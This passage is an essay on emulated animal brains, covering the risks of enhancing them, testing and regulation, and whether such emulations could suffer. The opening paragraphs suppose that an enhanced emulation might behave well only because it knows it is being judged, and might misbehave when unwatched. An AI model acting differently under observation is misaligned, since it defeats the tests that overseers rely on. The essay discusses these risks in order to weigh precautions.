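People also domesticated dogs while holding nearly all the power. Over thousands of years, they could feed and breed the friendly dogs and get rid of those that bit. The dogs had no idea that anyone was selecting them. An enhanced animal might understand that people were judging it, and they could then infer less about what it wanted from its good behaviour.

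A tame artificial animal might not stay tame if it were made more intelligent. A dog that never bites may still steal a steak when nobody is watching, and it is safe to live with partly because it can't open the fridge, order food or lock its owner out of the kitchen. A much cleverer dog would have many more ways of getting food, and a weaker response to stress would not stop it from using them. Generations of good behaviour would be useful evidence about animals at that level of intelligence, but anyone who enhanced them would have to start testing again.

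### Precautions and their costs

As a precaution, a commenter on the essay suggests emulating fruit flies first, then mice and perhaps small primates. Researchers could then find out which biological details matter while working with brains that aren't generally intelligent. However, each success could also produce an emulated brain that someone else could enlarge.

McCluskey would prefer some people to be uploaded before any bonobo becomes superhuman. Researchers could achieve this by holding back work on apes, but he says that most ways of holding it back would also delay human emulation. He doesn't welcome that delay, partly because he hopes to be uploaded before ageing does too much damage. If researchers skipped apes altogether, the first human volunteers would face a greater risk, because the scan would destroy their brains and nobody would have tested the method on a closely related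 species.

He would rather encourage human emulation with clear laws about who will own an emulated person's labour, so that investors know what they could expect to earn. But politicians would have to pass these laws while people were still arguing about whether an emulation is a person, and careless campaigning could provoke a backlash. If the essay is right, hurrying towards human emulation would also release dangerous knowledge sooner.

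Governments could restrict who may own or run emulated animals, for instance by allowing only organisations with little reason to enhance them. This would rule out many harmless uses and leave fewer independent researchers to find mistakes. McCluskey says he would still worry about stolen copies.

Researchers could also keep their methods secret. In *8 examples*, Byrnes estimates that secrecy would probably leave a couple of years at most between the first uploads and other kinds of brain-like AGI. It would also slow the research, since a closed team would have to solve every problem alone. Byrnes doubts that any team could produce a human emulation this way.

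The author would go further and discourage AGI research itself, through treaties, professional rules and social disapproval. This might delay dangerous AI considerably, but it would make scientists afraid to share ideas, some of which could have led to medical treatments. Byrnes doubts it would work, because governments would have to police people who experiment with small models and publish the results online.

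Finally, developers could test an emulated animal before enhancing it. The commenter thinks this would be easier than testing whether an AI shares our values, because ordinary scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a living one. But a faithful copy of an aggressive animal would pass this test. After enhancement, researchers would have no living animal to compare the emulation with, so they would have to look directly for dangerous behaviour.

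Showing that an enhanced animal rarely attacks people could take a very large number of trials. If it attacks nobody in n independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident only that it attacks in fewer than about 3/n of such situations. After 3,000 peaceful trials, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. If a thousand copies each met 100 people a day, they would have 100,000 encounters, and that rate would mean about 100 attacks a day.

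An artificial animal that keeps learning may also change after it passes its tests. Byrnes raises this problem for brain-like AGI in general, saying that developers would have to keep stopping the system to check what it had learned and what its goals were. A company that did this carefully could lose to a competitor that let its system run continuously.

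## Whether artificial animals could suffer

Researchers who test an emulated animal for dangerous behaviour might have to frighten or hurt it thousands of times, which would be cruel if it felt what a living animal feels.

Most software gives little reason to suspect suffering. A language model can write that it is in pain because people have written such sentences, and the "happiness" of an Ecotwin animal is a number that its designers chose to calculate. An emulated mouse is a harder case. If living mice suffer because of how their brains work, a faithful copy would reproduce those workings. If someone pinched its simulated tail, it would squeal for the same internal reasons as a living mouse, without being programmed to squeal.

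The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue more generally in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They mainly discuss AI systems that resemble people, but mention that the argument also works for mammals. Anyone who would protect a living mouse but not an accurate emulation of it therefore has to identify a relevant difference between them.

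### Wet storms and working calculators

Functionalists think there is no such difference, because a mental state depends on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. Arnold Zuboff defends this view in *What Is a Mind?* by imagining that a gadget replaces one chunk of a person's brain and does exactly what the chunk did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person speaks and behaves as before. Zuboff thinks it would be absurd to say that her experience had changed. If so, the chunk's material never mattered, and the same argument applies to each remaining chunk until gadgets have replaced the whole brain.

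The weak point is the claim that this is absurd. The person's experience might fade as the gadgets took over, and she couldn't report the change because her speech depends only on the signals.

John Searle rejects functionalism in *Can Computers Think?* He points out that if a mind were just a program, a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program. Searle believes that brains produce minds through their particular biology, while a program only manipulates symbols. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thinks a simulation of a brain doesn't feel pain either.

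The disagreement is about whether pain depends only on what a brain does or also on what it is made of. If being in pain consists of detecting damage, putting it ahead of everything else and learning to avoid it, an accurate emulation would be in pain, just as a simulated calculator really adds. If pain also needs something physical that only neurons have, the emulation would simulate pain without feeling it, just as a simulated storm contains no water. Watching an emulated mouse can't settle this, because it would behave the same way in either case.

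Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes an intermediate position, Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation made of point neurons could act like a mouse and feel nothing, and even a much more detailed one might feel nothing. Tyler Bancroft argues that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so a computer can in principle simulate them to any precision. This addresses worries about missing detail but not Searle's objection, since a computer could simulate a storm just as precisely without producing one.

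### Sandberg's assumption

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg recalls turning off his office computer one evening and realising that he was deleting a neural network. He says it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor, but he thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, under which an emulation should be "treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). An experimenter would then assume that an emulated mouse has a mouse's interests, such as avoiding pain.

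Sandberg leaves open whether emulations would suffer. He expects that people will never agree on whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it. He would rather researchers waste some time and money protecting a program that feels nothing than risk torturing a feeling animal because they wrongly assumed it couldn't suffer.

He told Ars Technica that an emulation would be too poor a copy to worry about if its electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that it wasn't conscious, though he found that case closer to worrying. He hopes an emulated human will eventually provide better evidence, because we could ask it whether it was in pain. However, an accurate copy of a person would say yes whether Zuboff or Searle was right.

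Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, argues in its article *What if software could suffer?* that if basing respect on the capacity to suffer leads to rights for software, we should question whether we have understood animal rights properly. This argument will persuade only readers already sure that protecting software is absurd. Sandberg's assumption also adds no new rights, because it gives the copy only what people already owe the animal.

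### Pain relief, deletion and reruns

A laboratory that followed the assumption would have to relieve pain. Sandberg suggests "virtual painkillers", which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain, or building the emulation without a pain system. This would suit a study of how mice see, but not a study of whether a new drug causes pain or nausea, because the emulation would be useful only if it could register them. A mouse can also suffer from fear or hunger, and Sandberg warns that virtual worlds may be too boring for the animals in them.

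Deletion is less straightforward. According to Sandberg, death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it irreversibly ends an animal's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, which he calls a partial death. A careful laboratory could save each emulated mouse before switching it off, and erase the last copy only for reasons that would justify killing a living mouse. Laboratories routinely kill mice when an experiment ends, so this limit would not be very strict.

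Restoring a backup doesn't undo pain that has already happened. Suppose a researcher runs a painful test on an emulated mouse 100 times, restoring the mouse from the same backup before each run. The mouse never remembers an earlier test, but if it can suffer, it has suffered 100 times. The laboratory would then have to count runs as it now counts animals, and justify the number.

Extending existing animal welfare rules to emulations would do little for copies of animals that the rules barely protect. Ars Technica notes that even the strictest laboratory standards barely restrict what researchers do to invertebrates, which would include emulated flies and worms. Chomanski points out that the main US animal welfare law excludes rats and mice, the animals researchers use most, so extending it to emulations could leave out the mammals likely to be emulated first.

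Emulations are also unusually easy to harm, because anyone with access to the computer can copy, change or erase them. Chomanski suggests letting people sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages, which would reward them for finding abuse. He admits this would also give them a financial interest in abuse happening. For human emulations, he prefers protection companies that compete for customers, but an emulated mouse couldn't choose a company or sign a contract.

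### Damaged copies

The first emulations of any mammal will probably contain many mistakes. A wrong guess about whether one type of synapse excites or inhibits could leave an emulated mouse's pain neurons firing when nothing is hurting it, or disable the circuit that normally calms it after a fright. If the mistake also affected movement, the mouse might lie still and show no sign of distress. A virtual painkiller that blocked the usual pain pathway might not relieve pain that began elsewhere.

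The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned in 2003 that conscious machines could suffer. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes him comparing the first such machines to infants engineered to have mental disabilities. The machines would suffer from their defects, and nobody on an ethics committee would represent them. Metzinger wants to ban research that aims at artificial consciousness, according to Chomanski, while John Basl prefers milder precautions.

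Sandberg's assumption gives the least guidance on badly damaged emulations. The activity of such an emulation is unlike a healthy animal's, which is evidence that it isn't conscious, yet it may be similar enough to feel something. Researchers would be wise to treat it as a sick animal until its activity had become unrecognisable. Sandberg says we would have a duty to care for brain-damaged human emulations, and a laboratory might end up with many that it could neither cure nor delete. Laboratories put badly injured mice down, so treating an emulated mouse like a real one would at least let them switch it off if it were suffering.

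Copying and speed could make a small mistake very costly. If n copies each run at s times normal speed for t hours, and each has a probability p of being able to suffer, the expected suffering is

p × n × s × t hours.

Suppose a laboratory leaves 1,000 copies of an emulated mouse running from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 63 hours. They run five times faster than a living mouse, which is an optimistic speed. If they can suffer, a fault that keeps all of them in pain throughout would cause 1,000 × 5 × 63 = 315,000 hours of pain, or about 36 years. If there is only a 10% chance that they can suffer, the expected amount is about 3.6 years.

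The result assumes that a mouse running five times faster has five times as much experience in an hour, and that every copy counts separately. Philosophers dispute the second assumption when copies are in exactly the same state. If 1,000 identical mice count as one, the total falls to 315 hours, or 13 days. Slow hardware would also reduce the total, because at a seventy-first of normal speed each mouse would live through only 53 minutes of the weekend.

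### Whether the virtual flies of 2026 can feel anything

The public mostly treated the virtual flies of September 2026 as a joke. Mineault reports that people launched joke cryptocurrencies, used a fly as a day trader and made one watch short videos. Others were uneasy, including a Reddit user who suggested that the programmers were torturing the fly and building Roko's Basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. When Eon Systems released its fly in March, someone on another forum had asked whether running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions would make the world better.

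Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His reasons are that a connectome leaves out much of the biology and that most of the demonstrations lack a full loop from sensation to movement. These are strong reasons to deny that the flies are uploads, but slightly weaker reasons to deny that they are conscious, since nobody knows which of the missing details consciousness needs.

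Sandberg's test leads to the same conclusion and relies on less theory. The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly model stop firing almost as soon as its input stops, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. Sandberg would accept this kind of mismatch as countervailing evidence.

To cast doubt on the claim that an emulated fly doesn't suffer, builders would first have to give it continuous neural activity that resembles recordings from living flies. The connectome itself would have to turn what the fly senses into what it does. The fly would then need neuromodulation and lasting internal states, so that an injury changed its behaviour for minutes or hours instead of setting off a single reflex. It would also have to learn from harm, which the *Doom* fly hasn't yet been shown to do.

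None of these features would prove that the fly was conscious, and people don't conclude that ordinary AI systems feel pain because they learn. Together, though, the features would remove the obvious differences between the copy and the animal. Researchers could test the copy as they test living animals, by checking whether it gives up food to avoid a harmful stimulus and whether a virtual painkiller makes it less willing to do so. If it passed, people who think living flies might feel pain would need an argument like Searle's to deny that the copy might too. Many people doubt that living flies feel pain, so an emulated mouse would raise the question much more forcefully.

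### Replacing laboratory animals

Emulations could also prevent a great deal of suffering. Sandberg calls a perfect software copy "the ideal lab animal" in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015). According to the Harvard Political Review, virtual experiments would let scientists control conditions precisely and study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones.

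A more accurate emulation is a better substitute for a living animal, but it is also more likely to suffer. Sandberg suggests that an experiment too painful to do on a living animal may be too painful to do on its emulation. The number of emulations also matters. If a laboratory replaces 50 living mice with 5,000 emulated ones and causes each the same pain, the expected suffering falls only if the chance that the emulations can feel is below 1%.

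Virtual painkillers could be far more effective than real drugs, which could completely change the balance between harm and benefit. Many experiments also don't need a whole animal. A researcher studying one circuit in the visual system can simulate only that circuit, which gives much of the benefit with very little risk of suffering. The most troubling cases are studies of pain, fear and depression, because the researcher needs the states that would make the experiment morally wrong.

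Gizmodo reports Sandberg's point that accurate simulations will probably require experiments on living animals first. The harm to those animals could be justified, since one good emulation might replace laboratory animals for decades, but the experiments would have to happen before anyone knew whether the emulation would work.

### Settling the ethics in advance

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that people should decide how to treat emulations long before they can build them. One reason is that emulations cost far more to develop than to run, so a company could sell huge numbers of copies soon after making the first. Another is that nobody profits from emulations yet, so people have no incentive to discount their interests. Emulations could also arrive sooner than expected if AI speeds up the research.

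An invented company, OpenMind, illustrates the danger. It has emulated flies, mice and monkeys, and now makes Emma, an emulation based on thousands of human brains. At first Emma's thinking is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustment, she seems to be in a state like dreaming or psychosis. The company deletes many versions of her, hurts her to discourage unwanted thoughts and tricks her into believing that she has escaped, all to check that she is safe. In one stage she lives through about 10 million years in less than two years of real time.

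Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs such a company might commit. An emulated mouse wouldn't benefit from a vote, and deceiving it might matter less, but it could still suffer, die and spend its life confined. They add that emulations might experience harms we can't imagine, which would be especially hard to spot in a damaged animal. Their argument also raises a problem for safety tests done before enhancing an animal, because a test realistic enough to show how it behaves under threat may have to make it feel threatened.

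A company might promise to make up for the harm by giving its emulations plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad compare this to free-range farming, which people could choose but mostly don't because other meat is cheaper. They also argue that pleasure for one copy can't make up for a wrong done to another. On that view, creating a million contented flies would not justify having created damaged ones earlier, although someone who cares only about total happiness would disagree.

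Bradley and Saad want to delay such systems until these problems have been solved, though they don't think ethical treatment is impossible. If artificial animals were delayed, laboratories would go on using living mice in the meantime, a drawback that doesn't arise in Emma's story. Delaying only emulations of whole mammals would avoid much of this drawback, since researchers could still replace animals with models of single circuits and organs.
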